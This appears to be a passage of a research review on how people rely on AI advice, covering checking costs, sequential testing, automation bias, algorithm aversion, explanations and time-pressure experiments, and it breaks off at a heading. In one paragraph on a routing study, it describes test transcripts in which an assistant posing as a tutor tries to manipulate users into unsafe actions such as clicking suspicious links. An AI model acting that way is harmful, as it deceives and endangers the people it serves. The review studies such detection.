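A low threshold leads to many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have a bleed, a prevalence of 1%. The program flags 90% of the bleeds (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of the other patients (its specificity). It raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct. That is still above the 10% threshold, so the doctor should act on every alarm if she cannot get more information.

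If a needless transfer counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 9, acting on every alarm gives a total loss of 585, from 495 needless transfers and 10 misses. Ignoring the program and sending everyone home gives a loss of 900, from 100 misses. Yet ignoring the program is more accurate, with 99% of decisions right compared with 95% for acting on every alarm.

Counting accepted wrong advice is equally misleading. The doctor who acts on every alarm accepts all 495 false ones, and the traditional method scores each as over-reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only changed answers, but all 495 still count against her, because without the program she would have correctly sent those patients home. Training her to ignore alarms would improve her score on both measures but leave more patients with untreated bleeds.

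In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) make two objections to judging decisions by accuracy in hindsight. First, a doctor may reason soundly from a photograph that melanoma is the most likely diagnosis and then learn that the patient has psoriasis. Second, even when psoriasis is more likely, following up as if it were melanoma may be right, because delay would do so much harm if the patient did have melanoma.

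*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) separates "outcome-graded" reliance, which depends on whether the advice turned out to be right, from "strategy-graded" reliance, which depends on whether following it was a good policy. Guo and colleagues measure the strategy-graded kind. If the alarm is the only information available, their ideal chooser also follows all 585, and the doctor loses nothing by doing the same. The 495 needless transfers are still undesirable, but the way to reduce them is to improve the program or gather more evidence before acting.

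### When a check pays for itself

Checking means taking time to find out whether advice is right before acting on it. If the advice has probability p of being right, and acting on it when it is wrong causes a loss L, then a doctor who follows it unchecked has an expected loss of (1 − p)L.

If she checks, she catches a share s of the wrong advice, which saves (1 − p)sL on average. But she may also talk herself out of good advice. If she overturns a share r of the right advice, and each such mistake costs M, checking loses her prM. It also takes t minutes at a cost of c per minute. Checking therefore pays only if

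(1 − p)sL − prM > ct.

Suppose the advice is right 90% of the time, she catches half of its errors, and she loses 100 points whenever she follows wrong advice or overturns right advice. Each minute of checking loses her 1 point. If she never overturns right advice, checking saves 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 points, so it is worth up to five minutes. If she overturns 5% of right advice, she loses 0.9 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 of those points, so checking is worth at most half a minute.

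The table gives the longest worthwhile check, in minutes, for other values of p and r. A negative number means that checking does harm even if it takes no time.

| Chance the advice is right | Overturns no right advice | Overturns 5% | Overturns 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| 90% | 5 | 0.5 | −4 |
| 95% | 2.5 | −2.25 | −7 |

Small changes in either number can determine whether checking is worthwhile. A checker who overturns 5% of right advice is well worth six minutes when the AI is right 80% of the time, but does harm when it is right 95% of the time, because she has fewer errors to catch and more right answers to spoil.

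When both mistakes are equally harmful and delay does no harm, the rule reduces to the previous section's condition that good overrides must outnumber bad ones. The knee MRI readers did not meet that condition, so under these assumptions their overrides did more harm than good, even without counting the time they took.

The rule above assumes that a check takes a fixed amount of time, but the doctor can stop at any point, and she'll usually find the obvious errors first. Suppose she never overturns right advice and finds the remaining errors at a steady rate of 20% per minute, so that she has caught half after about three and a half minutes. With the same stakes, she should stop then, because the next minute would catch less than a point's worth of errors. If she checked for ten minutes, she would catch 86% of the errors but end up worse off than if she had never looked. A colleague who finds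 errors half as fast would do better not to check at all.

In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) use a similar rule to model a worker who can do a task herself, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and check the result. Her net gain from checking is the probability that the AI is wrong, times the share of errors she detects, times the value of a correction, minus the cost of checking. They assume she never overturns correct advice, so their rule favors checking more than the one above does.

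In Huang and colleagues' model, the worker puts in all the time and effort of checking but may bear only part of the harm from a failure. If a doctor feels only 40 of the 100 points of harm, a check that would be worth five minutes if she felt all of it is worth only two minutes to her. Her incentives explain why she checks less, though an observer might call it automation bias. The model shows that the work can get worse as a result, even though every worker is rational, and that a more capable AI can add to the problem because people who are poor at checking become more likely to delegate. Conversely, a doctor whose hospital blames her for missed bleeds but not for the queue outside has reason to check for too long.

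Huang and colleagues illustrated how to estimate the model's parameters from data, using one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% when using the AI. The AI alone matched them in 36.8%. From these figures, they estimated that the clinician had about a 9% chance of detecting an AI error. But the difference between 36.8% and 39.5% is only one case. The estimate also reflects only the net effect of the clinician's changes, so the clinician could have corrected several AI errors while changing almost as many right answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues also calculated that checking took more than 90% of the time the clinician spent on each case with the AI.

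An explanation can make checking easier, but only if it helps the person verify the answer. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that judges whether a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze to check the answer. If the AI highlights a path, she can follow it in seconds, which raises s and cuts t. She learns less from a broken path, because another route might exist. Most explanations instead list the features that influenced the AI. On the scan, this would be like highlighting the faint patch, which does little to settle whether the patch is blood.

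Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the AI's explanation allowed verification. All five in which it did showed complementarity. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three the AI's recommendations and confidence scores were enough without the explanations. The difference is large, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and the tasks that allow it differ from diagnosis in many other ways.

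### When to stop looking

The emergency doctor's third option is to keep the man and scan again. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* credits Pauker and colleagues (1980) with the standard analysis of this choice. The doctor should test when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. Below the "test threshold", the disease is too unlikely to be worth investigating, and above the "treatment threshold", she should treat without further tests.

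Suppose a second scan has the same sensitivity and specificity as the first, and its errors are independent of the first scan's. Count a needless transfer as a loss of 1, and the second scan, including the harm from waiting, as a loss of 0.2. For a patient with an alarm, transferring him has a lower expected loss (0.85) than sending him home (1.38). If there is time, scanning again before deciding is better still, with an expected loss of 0.38: 0.14 from bleeds that the second scan misses, 0.04 from needless transfers, and 0.20 from the scan and the wait.

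With these numbers, a second scan is the best choice for any patient whose probability of a bleed is between 3% and 41%. If the combined loss from the scan and the wait is 0.5, the range narrows to between 7% and 24%. If the loss is above about 0.77, a second scan is never the best choice, and the doctor should decide at once however unsure she is.

She also shouldn't rescan the 9,415 patients whom the program cleared, even if rescanning were free and instantaneous. It would find nine of the ten missed bleeds, saving 81 points, but it would also cause about 470 needless transfers, whose harm would outweigh that benefit.

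The statistician Abraham Wald worked out the general method for gathering evidence one observation at a time during the Second World War. In his sequential test, the investigator updates the odds between two hypotheses after each observation, accepts one if the odds cross the boundary set for it, and otherwise takes another observation. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that, for independent observations and two fully specified hypotheses, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

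In the example, an alarm multiplies the odds of a bleed by 18, and an all-clear divides them by 9.5. The first alarm raises the probability from 1% to 15%, which is between the boundaries, so she scans again. A second alarm would raise it to 77%, and she would transfer him. An all-clear would lower it to 2%, and she would send him home.

*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) adapts sequential testing to combine AI reports with costly human labels. The investigator uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities after an AI report, and can then pay people to label some of the items. The method assumes that the investigator knows how often the AI gives each output under each hypothesis, and that the items are independent. Independence also matters in the clinic, where a second alarm from the same program reading the same image adds no information.

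Waiting has extra value when an act can't be undone. Transferring a patient with an alarm straight away is better than sending him home, but it gives up the chance to learn from the second scan, and that chance is worth 0.47 here. Economists call this option value, and it is the strongest argument for caution before surgery or any other irreversible step.

However, if she can reverse the act at little cost, she can often act first and check afterwards. Suppose she could put him in an ambulance now, have a colleague read the second scan while he is on the way, and call the ambulance back at a cost of 0.3 if the scan is clear. This plan has an expected cost of 0.43, compared with 0.18 plus the cost of waiting if she scans first, so it is better whenever waiting costs more than about 0.25.

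Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, since a brain damaged by a bleed may not recover. Only patients who are bleeding suffer this harm, so the expected harm from each minute of delay rises with the probability of a bleed. The evidence that makes a scan worth checking therefore also raises the expected harm of delay. The later trials on sepsis, stroke and cardiac arrest concern conditions in which a delay of minutes or hours can be this harmful.

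The doctor also needs enough time to use what she learns. *On Risk and Time Pressure* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2022) models a person who must solve a problem by a deadline and can either pursue a risky first idea or think about alternatives. Thinking is worth less as the deadline approaches, because a new idea still has to be carried out. When effort is costly, an optimistic person with plenty of time starts with the first idea, turns to thinking if it fails, and goes back to it if no alternative appears in time. A tighter deadline can lead her to think sooner, while thinking is still useful. The paper's main example is an entrepreneur whose funding is running out, but the same reasoning implies that a worthwhile check on a patient is usually best done early.

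### When attention is scarce

People can also choose what to focus on and how closely. Economists model this choice as "rational inattention", in which the mental effort of taking in information is proportional to how much uncertainty it removes. *Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) uses such a model to study a person who, with no mental effort, receives accurate but sometimes incomplete information from a machine. In the model, the machine always improves her overall accuracy, but she may make more errors of a particular type, such as false positives. She may also put in more effort than she would without the machine, which happens when she is most constrained, for instance by time pressure or multitasking.

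*Workplace machine learning improves accuracy, but increases human's workload, too* (ESMT Berlin, 2023) applies this to a doctor. The machine reduces the number of sick patients she misdiagnoses, but if the disease is rare and time is short, it increases another kind of misdiagnosis and takes her more mental effort. Since total accuracy can't fall in the model, the added errors must be healthy people she diagnoses as ill.

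The invented program produces the same pattern. Without it, the doctor knows only that each patient has a 1% chance of a bleed, which is too low to justify a second scan, so she sends everyone home with no effort and no false positives. With the program, she orders 585 second scans, finds 81 bleeds and transfers about 25 patients needlessly, and her accuracy rises from 99% to 99.6%. The program greatly improves her decisions but adds to her work, so it would disappoint a manager who bought it to save her time.

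Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) prove in *Does AI Help or Harm?* that advice never lowers the average quality of a rational person's decisions when the truth can take only two values, such as bleed or no bleed. This holds for any set of actions and a broad class of attention costs. When the truth can take three values, advice can lower average decision quality.

In one example, 10% of patients are severely ill and gain 3 points from treatment, 30% are mildly ill and gain 1, and 60% have a condition that makes treatment harmful and lose 3. Without advice, a doctor investigates before deciding whom to treat, and her decisions gain patients an average of 0.364 points. An AI then identifies the severely ill without error, and she treats them. Treatment would harm two thirds of the remaining patients, and finding the mildly ill among them is no longer worth her attention, so mildly ill patients she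 would have found without the AI go untreated. The average gain falls by 17.6%, to 0.300 points.

The AI is never wrong and the doctor never reasons badly. She also saves attention worth 0.244 points per patient, so her net score, after subtracting the attention she uses, is 0.300 with the AI and 0.120 without it. Whether this is an improvement depends on what she does with the attention she saves. Her patients are worse off if she only spares herself effort, but if she spends the time on other patients, they may gain more than hers lose. Chen and colleagues recommend that audits record follow-up tests and reviews as well as final decisions, since an audit of the AI's accuracy would find nothing wrong here. They also show that wherever harmful advice is possible, there is a way of making advice steadily more informative that first lowers decision quality and only later raises it.

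### The numbers that are usually missing

The easiest quantity to estimate in the checking rule is p, but an average can hide large differences between tasks. In *The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, one model was right 93% of the time across all workflows but only 32% of the time on reconciling accounts. Anyone who used the overall figure for that task would have checked far too little. Confidence scores can help identify doubtful cases, but the cut-off that would have required the least checking is known only after the errors are found. A firm has to choose a cut-off from a pilot sample, and it may not hold for new work.

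People don't necessarily learn p from experience. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* describes research by de Véricourt and Gurkan showing that the context in which people work can prevent them from finding out whether the machine decides better than they do. They may then keep wrongly overriding it even if they have no aversion to algorithms. For example, a doctor who overrides an alarm and sends the patient home may never learn whether the patient had a bleed.

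Estimating s and r requires a record of what the person would have done before and after checking, the correct answer in each case, and enough cases to tell s and r apart. L and M depend partly on values, such as how many needless transfers are worth making to avoid one missed bleed, and clinicians usually settle such questions by intuition. Estimating the cost of delay, c, requires knowing how quickly patients with and without the condition get worse, and who else is waiting for the doctor. Experiments are needed to find out how time pressure changes s and r in practice.

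Someone who knows only some of these numbers can still use the rule to work out what the others would have to be for a check to be worthwhile. If a check would save 5 points on average and takes ten minutes, it is worth doing only if each minute of delay loses less than half a point. A doctor may not know the exact loss per minute but still be confident that it is far above or below half a point.

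## Experiments with members of the public

Experimenters can plant errors in the advice they give students and online volunteers to see who notices them, which hospitals can seldom do with medical advice. In one of the best-known experiments of this kind, *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who flew in a simulated cockpit with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment.

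Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched gauges and a map. They pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the plane passed a marker. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges never did.

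Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the aid did not announce it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Yet they underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 82% when the true figure was 94%.

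In the 1999 paper's experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, and students without it to 83.7. Students without the aid did better only on the 12 events where it failed. The abstract reports that result as people without the aid out-performing those with it, and Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) treated it as cause for alarm about cockpit design. The experiment is the standard example of automation bias, but its overall scores also make it an example of augmentation. It is a weak example of complementarity, because a student who always followed the aid would have scored 88.

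### Aversion and appreciation

By 2015 researchers were also worried about the opposite problem, that people reject algorithms that outperform them. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with more than 2,300 people. In the first, people used data from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done on their course. Before the main task, some saw how accurate their own forecasts were, some saw how accurate a statistical model was, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for the next ten students.

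The model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, and their own $1.38. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had just watched it beat them. Seeing the model's errors lowered their confidence in it, while seeing their own larger errors hardly affected their confidence in themselves. The same thing happened when people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, a task on which they made nearly twice as much error as the model. (In one of the two airline studies, the effect was not statistically significant among people who had seen the model win.)

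Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the reverse. They asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, suggested 163 pounds, and let them guess again. They told some people that the suggestion came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. People moved 45% of the way towards the suggestion if they thought an algorithm had made it, and 30% if they thought people had. The same preference appeared when people forecast songs' chart positions and who would find whom attractive. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, the average prediction was that people would prefer human advice.

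Both findings can be true because the participants knew different things. Logg and colleagues' participants had never seen the algorithm make a mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants who had not seen the model's results either preferred it to human judgement or were indifferent. People's choices also depended on the alternative to the algorithm. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone's results, 88% of people chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. Some apparent algorithm aversion may therefore be attachment to one's own opinion.

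People who prefer algorithms can still under-rely on them. In another of Logg and colleagues' experiments, the algorithm's estimate drew on the guesses of 314 people, so participants would have done best to adopt it completely. They moved their own estimates only about a third of the way towards it.

Dietvorst and colleagues' first study (2015) also made people accept all ten of the model's forecasts or none. In a follow-up study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) attributes this to a greater sense of control. People who receive advice and keep the final say already have that control, so the first study may overstate how often they would reject good advice.

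Recent reviews suggest that neither reaction is universal. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found a slight average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation, which depended heavily on context. Another review, which according to MIT Sloan covered more than 160 studies, found that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment (MIT, *How we really judge AI*). But preferences are a poor guide to how people use advice. For example, the students in the cockpit experiment underrated their aid, yet followed it when it was wrong.

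### Explanations

Whatever people think of AI in general, they need a way to tell good advice from bad in each case. Many researchers hoped that explanations would provide one.

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,621 people to work alone or with an AI that showed its answer, its confidence and, in most versions, an explanation. People judged whether reviews of books or beers were positive, or answered questions from a law-school admission test. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and so did not improve accuracy. Guo and colleagues later reanalysed the law-school data.

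Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed these data in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, separating the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. The last two columns show how many percentage points better or worse people did with the AI than alone.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 87.7% | 84.0% | 91.2% | +6.3 | −10.9 |
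| Beer reviews | 81.5% | 84.0% | 88.9% | +11.3 | −13.2 |
| Law-school questions | 58.2% | 65.0% | 69.3% | +24.7 | −14.2 |

People with the AI beat both people alone and the AI alone on all three tasks. But they did worse than people alone on each of the 23 questions the AI got wrong. Riedl and Weidmann treat this as a sign that one-way advice works because people defer to the AI, and that it produces no real collaboration.

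That seems too harsh. When a question has only two possible answers, wrong advice can hardly help anyone, because a person who was going to get it wrong already agrees with the AI. Some loss on the questions the AI gets wrong is therefore close to inevitable, and it should be weighed against the gains elsewhere, which were larger here. But people achieved only between 21% and 38% of the possible improvement over the better of the person and the AI alone. To achieve all of it, they would have had to take every right answer from the AI and never be misled by a wrong one. The law-school result is also fragile. It rests on 20 questions, and when Riedl and Weidmann treated these as a sample from a larger set, they could no longer conclude that the pair outperforms the better of the two.

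In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) offer a possible reason why the explanations did not help people spot the errors. In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI, similar to those in Fok and Weld's example. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze. They made little difference on easy mazes, since people could check the answer without them. Higher pay for right answers also reduced over-reliance. These results roughly fit the rule for checking in the previous section. An explanation of why an AI labelled a review positive doesn't save the reader much work, because she still has to read the review.

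People may also look for the wrong things in an explanation. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI partners. The players saw explanations from two AIs and had to decide which answer, if any, to adopt. Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were among the best signs that an AI was right, but quotations and wording that resembled the question swayed the players more. Explanations that pointed to specific clues in the question were both a good sign that the AI was right and persuasive to the players, who gave up wrong answers 12% more often when they saw them. However, Gor and colleagues did not assign explanations at random, so these explanations may have been more common on questions where the players were ready to change their minds.

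### Answering first

Another approach is to make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such methods, which they call "cognitive forcing functions", with 199 people who made decisions about nutrition. One was the answer-first protocol, another made people wait for the advice, and the third showed it only if they asked. Taken together, the three methods reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away.

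People gave the lowest ratings to the versions that reduced over-reliance most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. So a hospital that adopted such a design might meet resistance from the staff who needed it. Lower over-reliance also does not guarantee better decisions. In the re-arrest experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, answering before seeing the advice did not help people tell good advice from bad.

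Gor and colleagues' quiz experiment shows that people who answer before seeing AI advice can still change their answers. Each team of up to three people agreed on an answer, saw what two AIs suggested, and then gave a final answer. The teams kept 98% of their right answers. When they were wrong and an AI was right, they switched to a right answer 94% of the time, compared with 16% to 41% in the four groups of doctors who did worse than their AI.

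About half the time, the quiz players had no answer at first or were not confident in it, so they had less to defend than the doctors. They were much more stubborn when an AI agreed with them. If one AI gave the same wrong answer as they did and the other gave the right one, they rejected the right one 64.5% of the time. Adding a second AI can therefore make decisions worse if it makes the same mistake as the person.

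The teams were right on 42.8% of questions before they saw the AIs' answers and 81.7% afterwards. Someone who always knew which of the two AIs to believe would have scored 77.6%, so the teams' score is strong evidence of complementarity. But the conditions were favourable, because the question writers had aimed for questions that neither people nor AIs could easily answer alone, and where each side's strengths would make up for the other's weaknesses. The teams also had a second discussion, and the extra time to think may account for some of the 5.5% of cases in which they reached a right answer that neither they nor the AIs had given at first.

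### Confidence and routing

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict strangers' incomes with an AI's help. Showing the AI's confidence, which is quicker to read than an explanation, led people to follow the AI more when it was more likely to be right, but did not make their decisions more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because people had too little knowledge that the AI lacked.

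Confidence scores can also be misleading. In the quiz tournaments, players gave an AI's confidence as the reason for only 2.2% of their decisions, and those decisions were right 52.3% of the time. The AIs came from different builders, and a confidence score of 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another.

The players did better when they decided in advance whether an AI should take part. On questions that went to whoever answered first, an AI could answer for its team without consulting anyone, and a wrong answer could lose points. A team could mute its AI to prevent this. Gor and colleagues estimate that muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams, and that these eight achieved 79% of the maximum possible gain. However, nearly three quarters of the decisions to mute came later than the ideal moment.

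Noti and Chen's experiment showed that people decide better when advice appears only where it is likely to help. Their system had to predict where that would be, as must any system that divides cases between people and an AI. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI's confidence is good enough to make that prediction.

The study used 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some tested expert knowledge or reasoning, some asked for facts, and some required understanding a long text. Others showed a transcript of an AI assistant at work and asked whether it was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model that is no longer current, answered each question 20 times, and its most common answer was treated as its final one. More than 420 people also took part, and three to five of them answered each question alone. They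 could search the internet and use other AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI entirely, so even the "unassisted" people may have had some help.

Xu and colleagues left out one source of questions, on which the AI was almost always right. They used 40% of the remaining questions to set the routing rules and tested the rules on the other 952. The AI was right on 68.9% of these, the majority of people on 49.9%, and the best routing rules on 69.3%. The best rules beat the AI alone by 0.4 percentage points, or about four questions. The experiment had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so routing may not have improved accuracy.

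People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, which limits how much routing could help. Even so, a perfect router would have scored about 78%, far above the actual result. The larger problem was that the AI's confidence did not show which questions to hand over to people. It was useless for this on the suspicious transcripts, where the AI was as confident when wrong as when right.

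This is unfortunate, because people could have helped most with the transcripts. In one set, an assistant posing as a tutor tried to get its user to do something unsafe, such as click a suspicious link. The majority of people judged 83.3% of these transcripts correctly, and the AI judged 81.7% correctly. People noticed the social manipulation, while the AI noticed technical threats. A router that recognised the kind of threat might have used both abilities.

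Participants spent about three minutes on each question, and the main comparison used three people's answers, so each question sent to people took about nine minutes of work. The routing rules sent between 1% and 7% of questions to people, which comes to between one and a half and ten hours of work for about four more right answers. This excludes the time people spent on questions that the router then gave back to the AI. The extra time may not matter on a quiz, but it would be too much for so small a gain if patients were waiting.

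Xu and colleagues then tried two ways of helping people with the questions on which the AI was least confident. In the first, 46 people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy on the 122 test questions was 38.3%, compared with 28.4% for people who had not seen the AI's answers. The AI alone scored 37.7%, only 0.6 percentage points below the people it helped. The accuracy of majority answers improved less, from 35.2% to 38.5%.

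Most of the gain came from people adopting right answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI's main answer was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Xu and colleagues interpret the difference as over-reliance, although people did no worse on the AI's errors than those who worked without its suggestions, whereas Bansal and colleagues' participants did much worse. Seeing two suggestions did little to help people catch mistakes. They tended to fix on the first and discount the second, even when the second was right.

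In the other method, the AI broke each question into about nine smaller ones, passed the fifth or so it was unsure of to people, and then assembled the final answer. This helped with questions that split easily into separate parts, such as questions about a long text. For the suspicious transcripts, however, none of the final answers were right. The AI had asked people about the content of the conversations, such as gardening advice, but never about whether the assistant was doing anything suspicious. Over all 122 questions, the method scored 26.3% by individual answers, slightly below people working alone. Routing between these answers and the AI's own raised the score to about 39%, roughly what routing achieved without any assistance.

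All the participants were lay people. Experts might have caught more of the AI's errors on expert questions, but newer models are stronger than GPT-5-mini, so there are fewer errors to catch.

### Conversation

In all these experiments except the cockpit one, the AI gave its answer and the person accepted or rejected it. A chatbot lets people ask questions, object and supply facts that the AI lacks. Riedl and Weidmann analysed data that Chang and colleagues had collected from 667 people. Participants answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a chatbot that used either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. Newer models have since replaced both.

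Working alone, people were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points, and that working with Llama raised it by 16, even though Llama alone was usually wrong. These gains are augmentation, because they are measured against people alone, though Riedl and Weidmann call them "synergy". There was also complementarity, since people working with either model were more accurate than both that model alone and people alone.

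Part of the explanation is that people were good at telling when to change their minds. In one arm of the experiment, 343 people committed to an answer before the conversation. Riedl and Weidmann took the cases where the person and the AI disagreed and added two rates: how often people kept a right answer, and how often they gave up a wrong answer for the AI's right one. Someone who follows the AI equally often whether it is right or wrong gets a total of 1, as Doctor One does. The participants got 1.47, compared with 1.3 for Doctor Two.

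The more surprising claim is that people improved even on questions the AI could not solve. If so, conversation produces answers that neither the person nor the AI had, which one-way advice cannot do. But "could not solve" means that the AI was right no more than half the time when tested alone, so it may well have supplied the right answer in some conversations. The comparison with one-way advice is also weak, because it sets Chang and colleagues' data beside Bansal and colleagues', which came from different people, different tasks and a different kind of AI. A better test of whether conversation itself makes the difference would give two randomly assigned groups the same questions and the same AI, let one group talk to it while the other received only one-way advice, and time both.

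Some people were better at these conversations than others, but they were not always the ones who did best alone (the correlation between the two abilities was only 0.34). Riedl and Weidmann had language models rate people's messages for signs that the writer was thinking about what the AI knew and needed to be told. People whose messages showed more of these signs did better with the chatbot but not alone. This does not prove that considering the AI's point of view causes better results, because a clear and complete message would earn a high rating even if its writer had not done so.

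Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. The choices ranged from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or any source they would normally use.

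When the chatbots received the descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than people who used their own sources.

In the transcripts, people often left out symptoms that mattered, and when a chatbot did mention the right condition, they often failed to include it in their final answer. This differs from the failures in the earlier experiments because the quality of the advice depended on what people told the chatbot. Calling a failure over-reliance or under-reliance means assuming that the advice would have been the same whoever received it.

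That may also be why Chang and colleagues' participants did so much better. They were given the whole question and all its possible answers, whereas a person with a headache has to work out which facts are relevant before asking for help. The models in the medical trial are now old, and better ones might ask for the missing symptoms, so the trial's figures are weak evidence of how well people would do with current chatbots. The gap between a chatbot's own score and its users' is harder to dismiss, because Bean and colleagues found that neither standard tests of medical knowledge nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how real people would do.

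## Experiments under time pressure and simulated danger

Few participants in the previous section's experiments had to hurry. The checking rule implies that when delay is harmful, a person should check less and accept more wrong advice. Several experimenters have measured how this affects accuracy, mostly by putting a timer on the screen.

### Prescribing against a clock

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, had online volunteers act as doctors to imaginary aliens. For each alien, the screen showed some symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. Some rules led only to a further symptom, which the person had to use in another rule. Everything needed was on the screen, so medical knowledge did not help. The best medicine scored 1, an acceptable but worse one scored 0.5, and any other scored 0.

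An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, for an average score of 0.70. It also named the intermediate symptom behind its recommendation, which people could check against the rules. Some volunteers had no advice, some saw the advice along with the puzzle, and some gave their own answer before seeing the advice. A fourth group got a random mixture of the three.

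To create time pressure, the researchers displayed one timer for the whole session and another that allowed 60 seconds per puzzle, plus 20 seconds to reconsider if the advice came afterwards. The only consequence of overrunning was that the digits turned red and went negative.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked in five-minute blocks, with the timers on in every other block. When advice came first, over-reliance was 51% without the timers and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. But people kept working fast after the timers were turned off, which made the two conditions harder to compare. So in the second experiment, each of 316 people worked for 20 minutes either with timers throughout or with none.

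| Advice (second experiment) | Score, no timers | Score, timers | Seconds per puzzle, no timers | Seconds per puzzle, timers | Over-reliance, no timers | Over-reliance, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Shown first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Shown after the person's answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Mixture | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

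Without timers, the three ways of giving advice did not differ significantly on any measure. With timers, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster than those who answered first, and scored about the same. This is probably because people who answer first must solve the puzzle before seeing the advice, while those who start with the advice can check the symptom mentioned in it or simply accept it.

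Swaroop and colleagues attribute the rise in over-reliance to anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust it too little. Adjusting takes effort, and people short of time stop sooner. Some of the rise may instead come from how the researchers measured over-reliance. They used the traditional count, which includes mistakes people would have made anyway, and judging by the scores of people without advice, hurrying caused many of those.

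Over-reliance rose by 18 percentage points, but the average score fell by only 0.03. The AI's advice was flawed on 40% of puzzles, so the rise affected only about 7% of all puzzles, and the inferior medicine still earned half marks on some of those.

Dividing the 20 minutes by the average times shows roughly how much each group got done. People under time pressure who saw the advice first would treat about 29 aliens and score 22 points. Those who answered before seeing it would score 17, and those without advice 14. Without timers, either kind of advice would lead to about 12 points. So if other patients are waiting, the hurried group that saw the advice first does the most good, even though it over-relies on the advice.

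The calculation is different for a single patient. Answering first added 0.02 right answers and took 14 seconds longer, which is worthwhile if the harm from a minute's delay is less than about 9% of the value of a right answer. Even that assumes the 0.02 gain was real, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### Who over-relied

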